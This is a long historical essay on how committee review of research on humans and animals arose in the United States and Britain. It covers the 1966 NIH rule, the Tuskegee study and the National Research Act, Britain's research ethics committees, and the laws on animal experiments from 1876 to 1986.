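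The July revision appeared two weeks after Beecher's article, but it addressed confusion over paperwork that an NIH official had already described in a memo of April 18. The original policy required a separate assurance of compliance with each grant application, and institutions kept sending a single one for everything they did. The revision allowed one assurance per institution.

The Brooklyn case is a much more plausible cause. An encyclopedia article, *Research Policy*, says that the case prompted Shannon to require review. Livingston planned his study within two weeks of the *Science* article, and his report mentioned the publicity. At the September 1965 meeting, one participant said that the Public Health Service would "look pretty bad" if the case went to court, because it had no way of knowing when its money was creating such a problem. The discussions of late 1963 are harder to interpret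 because they began after the injections but before the earliest press report that Frankel cites. Officials may have heard about the case privately or been following up concerns they already had.

The scandal did not determine what kind of rule NIH would adopt. Livingston's group knew about the publicity and still resisted a requirement. It argued that a code or standards from NIH would probably inhibit research, and preferred that a body outside the government write a statement of principles. Shannon found this part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory". He took it to mean that what scientists did inside their own institutions was no concern of the agency that funded them.

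Shannon based his case to the council on a change in clinical research. He said it had once consisted mainly of observing patients while treating them, but researchers were now manipulating both patients and healthy people to obtain new knowledge. He argued that a doctor in that position might not be able to judge the ethics of an experiment objectively, and should discuss it with colleagues first. He called keeping the government out of trouble a "minor" responsibility. Joseph Murtaugh, who directed NIH's planning office, told Frankel that the policy arose mainly from the agency's own perception of the problem, particularly the growth of experimental surgery.

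Officials explaining their own past work have some reason to credit foresight rather than embarrassment. Edgar and Rothman offer a less flattering explanation, that NIH moved early so that Congress would not cut its research funds. Even so, they describe the research community as "ahead of the curve of public demand". It seems most likely that NIH's own concern came first and supplied the idea, and that the Brooklyn case made it urgent. Six years of concern had produced a grant, a survey and much discussion, but no requirement. With the case in the news, NIH went from planning a study to imposing a binding condition in two years.

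The policy required a committee of the researcher's "institutional associates" to review each project in advance. The committee had to independently assess the rights and welfare of the subjects, the appropriateness of the methods for obtaining informed consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. The government did not define informed consent, partly because its lawyers could find little legal precedent. It also did not want to examine each experiment itself, because officials thought it infeasible, and in any case improper, for the federal government to supervise the procedures of tens of thousands of grants and contracts.

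The Public Health Service kept adding to the policy over the next five years. In December 1966 the Surgeon General confirmed that it covered behavioural and social research, but accepted that some such studies did not need fully informed consent. Social psychologists had complained that many of their experiments depended on deceiving the subject. Further revisions followed, until one official thought the policy had become "almost incoherent" and the service consolidated it in May 1969. As far as Frankel's account shows, none of these changes responded to a scandal. The people who wrote the policy in 1966 also left no sign that they knew the service's own staff were running the Tuskegee syphilis study, which would become the most notorious experiment in American medicine.

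### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the Public Health Service, with support from state and county health authorities, began to study the effects of untreated syphilis on Black men. It enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it in and around Macon County, Alabama. Many were sharecroppers. The researchers told the infected men that they had "bad blood", gave them meals and minor remedies, and promised to pay for their burials in exchange for permission to perform autopsies. Many of the men underwent painful spinal taps to check whether the infection had reached the nervous system. The study was originally supposed to last six months, according to Michael White's *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (2020).

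The treatment available in 1932 took at least thirty months, used toxic heavy metals and cured about 30 percent of patients. Penicillin provided a better treatment in the mid-1940s. The Public Health Service opened centres to treat syphilis with it, but decided that the Tuskegee data were too important to give up and that the men should remain untreated. The researchers did not entirely succeed. Robert White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, points out that the study's own publications list men who received treatment, including penicillin. This went against the study's design, and officials were angry when a doctor who was unaware of the study gave a participant penicillin.

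It is hard to say how many men the study killed. K95 Tulsa's *Tuskegee study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies* reports that by the time the story came out, seven had died of syphilis and another 154 of heart disease. Syphilis can damage the heart, so treatment might have prevented well over seven deaths, but some of the deaths from heart disease may have been unrelated to syphilis.

The study was never secret. Medical journals had published about a dozen articles on it over the previous twenty years, according to Medical Brief, which also quotes an official of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as saying in 2022 that American medicine had completely accepted it. A few doctors objected. According to EBSCO, one in Detroit read a published report in 1965 and wrote to the Public Health Service about the study's ethics, but received no reply.

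The most persistent critic was Peter Buxtun, whom the Public Health Service hired in 1965 to trace people with venereal disease in San Francisco. According to The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, which draws on interviews with him, he learned about the study from a conversation in the coffee room. He telephoned the CDC (then the Communicable Disease Center), which mailed him about ten reports. Buxtun's job was to persuade infected people to accept treatment, but the reports described government doctors doing the opposite. He read about the German war crimes trials at a library and wrote a comparison of the study with the Nazi experiments.

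In November 1966, nine months after the Surgeon General's order, Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the service's venereal disease section, to ask whether the men knew what the study was. Brown drafted a reply saying that they were volunteers who could leave at any time, but apparently never sent it. Instead he summoned Buxtun to a meeting in Atlanta in March 1967. John Cutler, an assistant surgeon general who had long been involved in the study, told Buxtun angrily that the work was serious and that the men had volunteered. Buxtun then read aloud a statement from one of Cutler's own reports that the men would not have taken part without the offer of burial expenses. In November 1968 Buxtun wrote to Brown again and warned that an experiment on an entirely Black group was "political dynamite".

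Brown did not answer, but in 1969 he convened a panel that included experts from outside the service. It decided against stopping the study.

By then Buxtun had left for law school. He tried for some time to interest journalists, and eventually Edith Lederer, a new reporter at the Associated Press, asked to see his documents and passed them to her bureau chief. Her more experienced colleague Jean Heller wrote the story, which newspapers carried on July 25, 1972. The study ended soon afterwards, and a class-action lawsuit later won the men and their families $10 million.

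### Why committee review did not stop it

The simplest explanation is that the 1966 order required review only for research grants to outside institutions, and Tuskegee was an internal study by the Public Health Service's own investigators. NIH's research hospital had used group review since 1953, but that policy did not extend to the rest of the service. This explains only the first year, however, because in 1967 the service adopted committee review for all its internal research too.

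After the press exposure, the government appointed a panel to investigate. In *Report on Charge III*, the panel's final report on research policy, Katz, Brown and colleagues identified another gap. Outside institutions had to keep reviewing research after approving it, but internal programmes relied on investigators to tell a committee about significant changes or new problems. The Tuskegee study was 35 years old when internal review began, and its investigators were not proposing to change anything. Katz and colleagues could not discover why internal research was exempt from continuing review.

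The 1969 panel is more troubling for supporters of committee review, because a group of experts considered the study and let it continue. The investigators had asked for the review, which Public Health Service policy did not require. The only record is an unofficial summary, from which Katz and colleagues could not work out what the panel had considered or why it had approved the study. They thought a committee that applied the written guidelines would have had to ask why the researchers chose poor and uneducated men if informed consent was essential, and when they should have told the men about penicillin. But the guidelines did not answer these questions. Even after the study was exposed, scientists in the service disagreed about whether it had enough scientific merit to continue.

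Tuskegee therefore shows two failures. The rules did not cover research by the agency that wrote them, and the peers who examined the study shared too many of the investigators' assumptions to stop it. Extending the rules to internal research could fix only the first problem.

### From grant condition to statute

The federal government had formal rules for protecting research subjects, and required oversight bodies, before the Tuskegee story broke, contrary to The American Scholar. In April 1971 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), the Public Health Service's parent, extended committee review to all its grants and contracts for activities that put human subjects at risk, including those outside medicine. The policy listed the elements of informed consent, among them a description of the risks, a disclosure of alternative treatments and the freedom to withdraw. A guide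 from DHEW (1971), dated December 1, explained who should sit on the committees and how they should conduct their initial reviews. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on the same pattern for tests of new drugs that year.

Katz and colleagues counted more than 700 institutions that had set up committees to satisfy these policies. They also cite a survey by the sociologist Bernard Barber and his associates, who estimated that 85 percent of the committees already went beyond the government's requirements by reviewing all clinical research at their institutions, whoever funded it.

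The exposure created pressure to turn the existing policy into law. In 1972, Senator Jacob Javits introduced a bill to enact most of DHEW's requirements, while Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced one to create an independent federal board that could write guidelines, review research and stop experiments. Katz and colleagues favored the stronger approach and recommended a permanent National Human Investigation Board. They wanted it to be separate from DHEW because they doubted that an agency could dispassionately regulate research that it also conducted and funded. The board would hear appeals, publish important committee decisions so that others could learn from them, and run a no-fault insurance scheme for injured subjects.

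DHEW proposed formal regulations on October 9, 1973. In November, a National Institutes of Health notice, *Protection of Human Subjects* (1973), announced that a study group had drafted additional protections for children, prisoners and people institutionalised as mentally infirm. DHEW published its final regulations on committee review on May 30, 1974, and Congress passed the National Research Act in July. Missouri Western State University's history of these rules says the act required DHEW to turn its policy into regulations, but DHEW had already published them. The department had an obvious interest in showing Congress that it could regulate research without an independent board, though the dates alone do not prove that this was its motive.

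The act required institutions applying for Public Health Service grants or contracts for research on human subjects to give assurances that they had established an "Institutional Review Board" to protect the subjects' rights. It also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which could make recommendations but not regulate. Congress thus came much closer to Javits's approach than to Humphrey's, keeping the local committee almost intact and creating no strong national board.

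This supports the view that the Tuskegee scandal gave legal force to a form of review that already existed. The legal force still mattered, because before 1974 the requirement rested on departmental policy, which officials could revise on their own authority and had not enforced very hard. The NIH official in charge of the policy told the journalist Jessica Mitford that the department had never taken action to enforce its guidelines in any prison. A statute made the committees harder to abandon, and after the scandal the government could less easily leave them unsupervised.

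The 1966 requirement came before the Tuskegee study was exposed, but after the smaller scandal in Brooklyn. Publishing scandalous research did not reliably lead to reform. Journals had published the Tuskegee results for decades, and Beecher's 22 examples had also been in print before he collected them. Each case lacked somebody outside the profession who knew about the work and objected.

The National Commission's best-known work is the Belmont Report, published in April 1979. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) traces its origin to a conference in February 1976, where the commissioners reduced eight proposed principles to three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons covers the right to choose and the protection of people who cannot choose for themselves. Beneficence covers the balance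 of harm and benefit, and justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Unlike most of the commission's earlier reports, *The Belmont Report* (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, 1978) made no specific administrative recommendations. The commission asked the department to adopt it whole as a statement of policy. Michael White treats it as the source of the federal rules, but Nagai and colleagues conclude that it did not affect the basic sections of the 1981 regulations. Those regulations aligned the department's rules with the FDA's and relaxed the requirements for research with almost no risk, such as many surveys. In June 1991 the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991) announced the Common Rule, which an interagency committee had written to give federal agencies a shared policy.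 Katz and colleagues had complained 18 years earlier that there wasn't one.

### Whether the boards protect research subjects

The evidence on whether the regulations reduced harm is weaker than one might expect for a system of this size. Michael White argues that they have made harm less likely, citing the scarcity of recent abuses compared with earlier ones. That is some evidence, but abuses are easy to miss. The American Scholar lists a series of later cases, including a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that withdrew medication from patients with schizophrenia, and several psychiatric studies at the University of Minnesota that stayed hidden for years until subjects or their families went to reporters. These failures do not settle the question either, because boards have reviewed a vast number of studies and nobody can count the injuries they prevented by changing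 protocols.

Researchers knew early on that a committee's approval did not guarantee good practice. Barber's group found that, at two institutions, studies with high risks relative to their therapeutic benefits were almost twice as likely as those with a better balance to draw more than three-quarters of their subjects from ward or clinic patients, who tended to be poorer. Katz and colleagues thought committees too often secured consent in form but not in substance. They also criticised a provision that let a committee accept consent given after an experiment.

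The main structural criticism is that the boards belong to the institutions whose research they judge. Edgar and Rothman call the IRB, judged only by its formal structure, a "paper tiger". Its members are mostly researchers who must keep working with colleagues whose proposals they reject, and who know that any strict standard will also apply to their own projects. The institution chooses the members, decides how long they serve, and can punish an awkward one in ways that are hard to trace, such as delaying a promotion. The outside member might be a friend of a trustee. Edgar and Rothman are concerned that a board could consistently lean towards approval without ever making a mistake bad enough for anyone to notice, though they do not claim that most boards are corrupt.

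There are reasonable replies to this. An institution may not legally overturn its board's decision to disapprove a study, which gives the board more independence than most university committees have. Edgar and Rothman themselves describe a researcher who was notoriously casual about consent. His board insisted that one of its members be present whenever he obtained it, and the delays were so onerous that he left within months. They also credit the boards with transforming research on human subjects, and accept that a local committee can quickly tell a researcher what is wrong and how to fix it. A distant regulator would probably be slower, and the system's designers had reason to think that local scientists would care about their institution's reputation.

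But these replies mostly show what a conscientious board can do, and leave open how many boards are conscientious. The structure depends heavily on the commitment of volunteers. Boards spend much of their time on the wording of consent forms, yet rarely go to see whether researchers use that wording or whether patients understand it. The federal office that oversaw the boards lacked the money and staff for regular inspections, and made ten site visits in 1994.

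## Britain's research ethics committees, 1967–2011

Britain is the best-documented test of whether scandals drive research oversight, because Hedgecoe has studied the internal papers of the people who built its system. Some British researchers had to comply with the American grant rule of 1966, which also applied to foreign hospitals that took Public Health Service money. By the end of 1971 Britain had 238 research ethics committees, though no statute required them. The evidence supports Hedgecoe's view that scandals had little to do with later changes to the committees. It is less clear how the committees began, because a doctor named Maurice Pappworth had been publicly exposing dubious experiments since 1962.

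Most accounts of changes in ethics review rely on what doctors published at the time, which reveals little about why officials acted. Hedgecoe instead used about twenty years of government minutes, letters and memos from the late 1960s onwards, the archive of the Royal College of Physicians, and private papers on a government advisory group of the 1990s. Hedgecoe also interviewed nine policymakers, six people from the drug industry, and six academics or doctors who had commented publicly on the committees. The government files stop in the late 1980s, so the account of later changes depends more on memory.

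### American money and the Royal College of Physicians

In 1966, researchers at several leading teaching hospitals set up improvised committees to stay eligible for American grants. Desmond Laurence, of University College Hospital in London, thought the arrangements disorganised. He approached Max Rosenheim, the hospital's professor of medicine, who was also president of the Royal College of Physicians. Hedgecoe recounts in *A Form of Practical Machinery* that Rosenheim told Laurence to find two other distinguished researchers and write to the College formally. In their letter of September 1966, they pointed out that the new committees were unlikely to confine themselves to research with foreign sponsors, and asked the College to consider how to supervise human experiments in general.

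Rosenheim set up a committee that included all three signatories. It first met in May 1967 and issued a two-page report in July. Its main recommendation was that hospital authorities should ensure that every project had approval from a group of doctors, some of them experienced in clinical research. The report gave laypeople no role and did not explain in detail how the groups should work.

The American rule prompted other committees too. In spring 1968 the US National Institutes of Health refused to pay for a visiting researcher at Britain's National Institute for Medical Research unless somebody reviewed the ethics of the work. The institute set up a committee, which closed in 1970 partly because it had little to do. Sweden's first committee, at the Karolinska Institute, began in 1966 in response to the same rule.

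Porton Down, the government's chemical and biological warfare establishment, created an ethics committee in 1965, before the College's scheme. Experiments there had killed a 20-year-old serviceman, Ronald Maddison, in 1953, according to the University of Kent. Schmidt (2019) explains in *Creating a ‘Father Confessor’* that by the mid-1960s the establishment could no longer ignore serious ill effects among its staff and the service personnel it tested. It temporarily suspended tests of incapacitants, chemicals meant to disable people. Its scientists worried about legal liability and wanted an outside body to share the responsibility, so the committee was clearly a response to private alarm.

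### How the committees spread without a statute

The Ministry of Health liked the College's plan but did not want responsibility for it. The College had written that hospital authorities had a duty to ensure that research was ethical. These authorities were mostly laypeople, and officials did not want them to interfere with doctors' clinical decisions. Officials also feared that the National Health Service (NHS) would become liable for researchers' mistakes. The government's chief medical officer, George Godber, got Rosenheim to agree that the authorities only had to see that suitable arrangements existed. Officials then told hospitals that "the Committee's intention should be followed rather than their words".

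In May 1968 the ministry sent hospitals and consultants the College's report with a circular describing the proposed groups as "informal advisory bodies". The Patients Association, a campaign group, complained that the circular was white and that hospital administrators knew they only had to act on pink ones. The ministry denied that the colour meant anything.

Most hospitals complied anyway. When the ministry's successor surveyed 321 of them in late 1971, 238 had a committee, 51 were still deciding and 32 had decided they did not need one. But in a survey by the College earlier that year, only 74 percent of the responding hospitals with committees sent them all clinical investigations, and two hospitals gave drug trials as an example of research that did not need approval. In the later survey, 187 of the 238 committees consisted only of doctors.

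### The pressures behind later changes

Over the next two decades the College and the government gradually added to the scheme. In 1975 the health department suggested that committees recruit lay members from Community Health Councils, which represented patients in the NHS. In 1977 the Patients Association drafted a bill that would have made written consent compulsory for medical research, with up to three months in prison for offenders. The department considered the bill too restrictive, and Parliament never debated it.

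The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidelines on the Practice of Ethics Committees in Medical Research* (1984) described practice as "extremely variable". Some institutions reportedly let researchers choose whether to submit a project, and the College objected that this left the decision to an interested party. The department still did not require hospitals to have a committee.

The government took formal responsibility for research ethics committees in 1991, when the Department of Health issued the "Red Book", its guidelines for the local committees that district health authorities were to set up. Hedgecoe identifies two pressures behind this change. Researchers were complaining that different committees treated the same study differently, and the Conservative government wanted more control over the medical profession.

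Officials got the chance to act on the second when they heard that a consultant was letting trainee doctors examine anaesthetised women without their consent. Edwina Currie, then a junior health minister, called this indecent assault and threatened to tell the police about any further cases. The department drafted guidance on consent to treatment, and some officials saw an opportunity to extend the principle to research. Hedgecoe concludes that research misconduct did not cause the change. That seems right, but officials were still responding to private alarm about wrongdoing in a neighbouring field, clinical practice. This account relies largely on the recollections of one former civil servant.

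The multicentre committees of 1997 had a more commercial origin. Before then, researchers running a trial at many hospitals had to apply to the local committee for each one. According to one of Hedgecoe's interviewees, the minister saw drug research as "a good money-spinner for the UK" and the department wanted faster decisions. The new committees could approve research at more than four sites on a single application, although local committees could still veto it in their own areas. According to government briefing papers, the change was meant to make approving beneficial research more efficient, reduce delays and avoid duplicated work. Consumers for Ethics in Research, a group that advised people entering medical studies, had representatives on the advisory group that planned the committees. It asked for its name to be removed from the final report because it thought the report neglected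 its views.

In 2001 the department published governance arrangements that applied many of the multicentre committees' rules, such as those on membership, to local committees. Hedgecoe regards this as layering, because the rules already existed. The arrangements were part of a wider reform of NHS research, shaped partly by changes in European regulation. The College had started the scheme but was by then losing its place in it, and the 2011 revision did not mention its guidelines. The government established the Health Research Authority in December 2011, and it now organises a network of more than 80 NHS committees, according to *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2*.

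### What three scandals changed

If punctuated equilibrium describes British research oversight, scandals should also have led directly to changes in the committees. Hedgecoe examines three.

Philip Jones, a 21-year-old medical student in Cardiff, died of aplastic anaemia in July 1984, nine months after taking part as a healthy volunteer in a trial of the sedative midazolam. A paid volunteer had died in a Dublin trial that May. *Ethics and Drug Testing in Human Beings* (2010) reports that the state pathologist blamed the Dublin death on a reaction between the trial drug and a tranquilliser the man had received for a psychiatric disorder. The cause of Jones's death was less clear. When members of Parliament demanded regulation in April 1985, the health minister Kenneth Clarke replied that nobody yet knew whether the trial was responsible, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of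 debates. The opposition's Michael Meacher alleged that drug companies' ethics committees often consisted of their friends and associates. Clarke asked for evidence and said that every organisation that had examined the question thought statutory regulation unnecessary.

The government asked for advice. A College working party recommended independent scientific review of early trials in healthy volunteers, because many ethics committees lacked the toxicology expertise to judge them. It suggested that the health department's Medicines Division do this. The Medicines Commission, which advised the government, accepted many of the College's other proposals, including those on compensation for injured volunteers. But it did not address organised scientific review, and it rejected statutory regulation in favour of "a better system of self-regulation". In October 1989 ministers still had no plans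 to legislate (Hansard, 1989). This is Hedgecoe's strongest case, because people had died, the press had covered the deaths and a respected body had proposed a specific reform that the government did not adopt.

The Staffordshire case is harder to interpret. Between 1989 and 1993, doctors in Stoke-on-Trent tested whether reducing the air pressure inside incubators helped newborns who had trouble breathing. Some parents later complained that they had not known their children were in an experiment. In 2000, an official inquiry, the Griffiths review, criticised the local ethics committee for not knowing about informal guidelines, but accepted that this was not unusual for the early 1990s. It also recommended formal guidance on research governance, which the department issued in 2001.

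The Staffordshire inquiry did not originate the new rules, although the usual account is that Staffordshire produced them. The inquiry's members wrote that they were "well aware" the department was already working on the rules. This doesn't entirely rule out that the scandal influenced the reform, because the parents complained before the inquiry began and their complaints could have affected officials then.

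The third scandal concerned organs that hospitals had kept from dead children without their parents' knowledge or consent, most notoriously at Alder Hey in Liverpool. Alder Hey had some of the organs because of a backlog of post-mortem examinations, but its professor of pathology had requested most of them for research. *Young people's views about consenting to data linkage* presents the 2001 governance framework as a response to Alder Hey. Other writers present it as a response to the Staffordshire scandal, so people seem to have tended to explain the reform by whichever scandal they had in mind.

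The Alder Hey scandal led to the Human Tissue Act of 2004. Hedgecoe argues that this does not count as a change to the ethics committees, because the act affected many medical institutions and the committees only had to interpret it, as they do data protection law. Alder Hey did not remake the committees, which is what Hedgecoe set out to test, but the act did change the law on something researchers had done for decades, so at least one British scandal affected the regulation of research.

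### Pappworth and the origin of the committees

Pappworth is the most serious problem for Hedgecoe's account. He taught young doctors preparing for the College's membership examination, and some told him they were uneasy about the research they had to help with. Medical journals often rejected his letters about unethical studies, so in 1962 he described 14 of the studies in a literary magazine, *The Twentieth Century*. His 1967 book, *Human Guinea Pigs*, detailed 205 experiments in Britain and the United States, according to the Wellcome Collection's *Human Guinea Pigs and Human Experimentation*. Many exposed patients to procedures with no prospect of benefiting them, such as cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a tube into the heart.

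Newspapers and television covered the story, and Pappworth's 1962 article led directly to the founding of the Patients Association. Stephen Lock's biography for the Royal College of Physicians, *Maurice Henry Pappworth*, says the College would have acted more slowly without Pappworth. *Pappworth's Guinea Pigs* (Elliott, 2008) calls Pappworth's book "a major catalyst" for changes in the regulation of human research.

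The book cannot have prompted Laurence's letter, which came the year before, but the article could have influenced it. Laurence wrote to Pappworth in 1990 that the article had "prepared people's minds for it, including mine", and repeated the point when Hedgecoe interviewed him in 2007. The Wellcome Collection's *Correspondence, press cuttings and notes on human experimentation* shows that the College's registrar corresponded with Pappworth about human experiments in 1965, so the College knew about his concerns before the American rule existed.

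Hedgecoe answers that this background explains why doctors were receptive to committees, but not why the committees appeared when they did. The sequence of events supports this, since Pappworth's article had led to no committees in four years, while the American rule led to several within months.

Pappworth probably had more effect on the government than on the College. By 1967, his accusations and the Patients Association's letters had put the ministry under considerable pressure, and the College's report gave it something to show critics. In October 1971 he repeated his allegations on the radio. Within two weeks officials were arguing that they needed to find out how many committees existed, and a minister promised Parliament the results in November. The figure of 238 comes from the resulting survey. Hedgecoe accepts, in a footnote, that Pappworth's whistleblowing was one of the few cases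 in which a public scandal contributed to British policy debates on ethics review.

The injection of cancer cells into patients in Brooklyn, described in the previous section, probably hastened the American rule. British researchers may therefore have copied a policy that owed its timing to an American scandal, even if they were thinking only about their grants.

The civilian committees do not count as proactive even in the basic sense, because they were set up after Pappworth's first exposures. This is compatible with Hedgecoe's argument, which is about why they were set up. In Britain, the more immediate cause was American money.

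Hedgecoe does not generalise from Britain to other countries, and criticises scholars who assume that ethics review works the same way everywhere. Hedgecoe suggests that scandals reshaped the regulation of British doctors' clinical work but not of their research because medical researchers do not form a single profession that has an implicit contract with the public. This can't be the whole explanation, because American researchers were not a single profession either, yet the Tuskegee scandal led to a statute. The two countries' systems also diverged after Britain copied the American rule. Britain introduced a single review for large multi-site studies in 1997, while the US National Institutes of Health adopted a comparable policy only in 2016.

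## Animal research: from inspectors to committees, 1874–1986

Britain passed a law on animal experiments in 1876, more than ninety years before its government asked hospitals to arrange reviews of experiments on people. The law relied on licences and inspectors. The United States had no federal law on laboratory animals until 1966, and built its oversight around a committee at each institution. In both countries legislation followed public scandal, so animal research fits the common account better than research on people does. Scientists wrote voluntary rules before either law, but critics had already publicly accused them of cruelty.

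### The Norwich demonstration and the act of 1876

In August 1874 the French doctor Eugene Magnan gave a demonstration at the British Medical Association's meeting in Norwich. He strapped down two dogs and injected alcohol into one and absinthe into the other. The first dog died. The second had an epileptic fit, the effect Magnan wanted to show, according to Scientific American's *Charles Darwin and the Vivisection Outrage*. Some of the doctors watching were appalled. Hamilton, in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876*, recounts that the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog's restraints and called the magistrates.

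The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) used an 1822 law against cruelty to cattle and other large domestic animals to prosecute Magnan and the English doctors who had arranged the event. Magnan did not answer the summons, and the magistrates dismissed the case against the doctors for lack of proof that they had taken part. The Spectator wrote that Magnan would have been punished if he had appeared. Even so, campaigners could now argue that the existing law was poorly suited to laboratories.

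Norwich was not the first such controversy. In 1863 animal welfare advocates had exposed a veterinary college at Alfort in France, where students practised surgery on live horses. In 1871 the British Association for the Advancement of Science discussed a four-point code for physiologists:

- They should use anaesthetics whenever possible.
- Teaching demonstrations on live animals should be painless.
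- Only skilled people with proper equipment should do painful research.
- Veterinary students should not operate on live animals for practice.

This code was the closest British physiologists came to acting before a scandal of their own. But it gave nobody the job of applying it, and it seems to have had little influence even on leading physiologists. The *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*, which John Burdon Sanderson published with colleagues in 1873 for "beginners", mentioned neither the code nor anaesthesia. He later explained that anaesthesia was "a thing taken for granted" in his field.

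Parliament received two rival bills in May 1875. Frances Power Cobbe, who became the leader of the largest antivivisection society, had requested one. Charles Darwin, Thomas Huxley and Burdon Sanderson helped prepare the other, partly to head hers off. Neither passed, and the government appointed a Royal Commission, which examined 53 witnesses. The most damaging was Emmanuel Klein, who had co-written the *Handbook* and said he anaesthetised animals only to protect himself from scratches. Huxley, who sat on the commission, complained that Klein had done more for their enemies than the enemies could have done themselves. The historian Richard French, whom Hamilton cites, believes the commission would not have recommended any regulation without Klein's testimony.

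The UK's *Cruelty to Animals Act* prohibited painful experiments on living vertebrates unless the experimenter held a licence from the Home Secretary. By default, the animal had to be under anaesthetic throughout, and the experimenter had to kill it before it woke if it was seriously injured or likely to remain in pain. Scientists could not perform experiments to illustrate lectures or practise surgery. They could avoid most of these restrictions with a certificate stating that following them would defeat the purpose of the work. For example, one certificate allowed an experiment without anaesthetic, and another let the animal recover. Painful experiments on dogs and cats without anaesthetic also required a statement that no other species would be suitable.

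The certificates were a weak form of prior review. The president of one of several scientific or medical bodies, such as the Royal Society, had to sign them, and usually a professor did too. The Home Secretary could disallow them, and his inspectors visited registered laboratories. No committee discussed the proposals, and nobody could prosecute a licensed scientist without the Home Secretary's written consent. An earlier draft of the bill had protected dogs and cats entirely, but the medical profession lobbied successfully against that protection.

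Researchers soon became involved in running the system. In 1881 Cobbe's society prosecuted the physiologist David Ferrier for allegedly operating on monkeys without the correct licence. The prosecution failed, but it frightened other physiologists, who helped to form the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research. By 1883 the association was discreetly reviewing licence applications and passing its recommendations to the Home Secretary. For about thirty years, the regulator therefore took advice from a body that represented the researchers it regulated.

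### What the Brown Dog affair changed

In February 1903 two Swedish antivivisectionists, Lizzy Lind af Hageby and Leisa Schartau, attended a demonstration at University College London as students. The physiologist William Bayliss stimulated the nerves of a brown terrier in front of about 60 people. The women said the dog was conscious and struggling, but Bayliss said it was anaesthetised. When Stephen Coleridge of the National Anti-Vivisection Society repeated the women's account in a speech, Bayliss sued him for libel and won £2,000.

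At the trial, Bayliss's colleague Ernest Starling admitted that he had broken the 1876 act by using the dog in an earlier experiment. He said he had wanted to avoid sacrificing a second animal. Coleridge had made his speech instead of seeking a prosecution because he thought the act was deliberately obstructive.

In 1906 antivivisectionists put up a statue of the dog in Battersea with an inscription accusing the college of killing it. Medical students attacked the statue and fought with police in central London in late 1907. The government had appointed a second Royal Commission in September 1906, more than a year before these riots, although Hamilton lists it among their consequences. The libel trial may have contributed to the appointment. Bates (2017), in *The Research Defence Society*, cites the view that the commission resulted from the persistence of the antivivisection movement.

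The commission reported in March 1912 that animal experiments were morally justifiable if the law provided adequate safeguards. In February 1913 the Home Secretary told Parliament that he would increase the number of inspectors from two to four and appoint a professional advisory body, according to Hansard (1913). The Royal Society and the medical colleges would help him choose its members. In August he declined to give dogs and cats the special protection that horses had.

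The new committee took over the lobby's work of advising on licences. Bates considers the change a way for the government to appear to act while doing nothing, and the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection thought it made no difference. The change did at least make the arrangement public, since the Home Secretary promised to publish the members' names. An anonymous contributor to The Spectator (1912), who strongly supported animal research, had predicted that the public would not mind where the Home Office got its advice.

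Britain kept this centralised system for a long time. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986 replaced the 1876 act and gave the national advisory committee a statutory basis, but neither law required laboratories to have their own committees. The Home Office made local ethical review compulsory only in 2000, according to *Ethics of animal research in human disease remediation, its institutional teaching*.

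### American voluntary standards, 1950–1965

American laboratory animal specialists organised well before Congress acted. In the late 1940s, veterinarians at research institutions in Chicago began meeting to discuss animal care. Their group became the Animal Care Panel, which held its first annual meeting in 1950. The field was growing quickly after the war, and the veterinarians faced practical problems, such as high rates of infection in commercially bred animals. Chicago also had a very active antivivisection movement, which especially opposed laboratories' use of dogs from pounds.

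In 1957 a committee of the panel recommended that the panel inspect and accredit animal breeders, but the panel did not adopt the idea. Its attitude changed two years later. Clark reports in *AAALAC Origins* that the Humane Society of the United States made accusations of cruelty in the fall of 1959, and the panel appointed a committee to investigate complaints at any institution that invited it. The members found they had no criteria for judging what they saw, so they began to write some.

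The panel's specialists spent two and a half years on the *Guide for Laboratory Animal Facilities and Care* under a contract from NIH, and the Public Health Service published it in 1963. They then tested accreditation with pilot visits to four universities. In April 1965 they incorporated the American Association for Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care (AAALAC), with 14 founding member organisations, including the American Medical Association and the drug manufacturers' trade body. Institutions applied voluntarily, and a team of specialists inspected them against the *Guide*.

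AAALAC existed a year before the first federal law, but it grew out of a committee that the panel had set up to answer public accusations, and its founders were watching Congress. Bennett Cohen, who led the work on the *Guide*, wrote before the programme was complete that voluntary evaluation by peers was very different from most of the bills then pending. The accusations of 1959 may not amount to a full scandal, since the panel had no means of finding out whether they were true, but its members were still responding to outside criticism. They also had good reason to want their own system in place before Congress imposed one.

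### Stolen pets and the act of 1966

The public became much more interested when the animals were pets. In 1965 a Dalmatian named Pepper disappeared from a farm in Pennsylvania. Her owners, with help from animal protection groups, traced her to a research facility in New York, which had already used her in an experiment, killed her and cremated the body. *Sports Illustrated* told the story that November. In February 1966 *Life* published photographs of emaciated dogs at a dealer's property in Maryland, and compared such places to concentration camps. A speaker in ICARE's *History of US Animal Welfare Oversight* (2021), a panel discussion among former officials and committee chairs, recalled that the *Life* article caused an outcry that reached Congress. The Animal Welfare Act (then called the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act) became law in August 1966.

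The scandal and the law were both mostly about how laboratories obtained dogs. The National Academies' *How Do Laws and Regulations Govern the Use and Care of Animals?* describes the law's original purpose as preventing the theft of dogs and cats. The law required dealers to have licences and laboratories to register, and set standards for housing and transport. It covered only dogs, cats, monkeys and other primates, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits.

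The act also did not cover animals during experiments at first. According to *Animal Research*, the Department of Agriculture gained that responsibility only through amendments in 1970. Those amendments nominally extended the act to all warm-blooded animals, but the department's regulations then excluded rats, mice and birds. Rats and mice made up most of the 17 to 22 million animals that American laboratories were using each year by the early 1980s. Even for the species it covered, the department could not control the design or performance of experiments, as Pink Sheet noted in its coverage of a congressional study. No committee had to review planned experiments, either.

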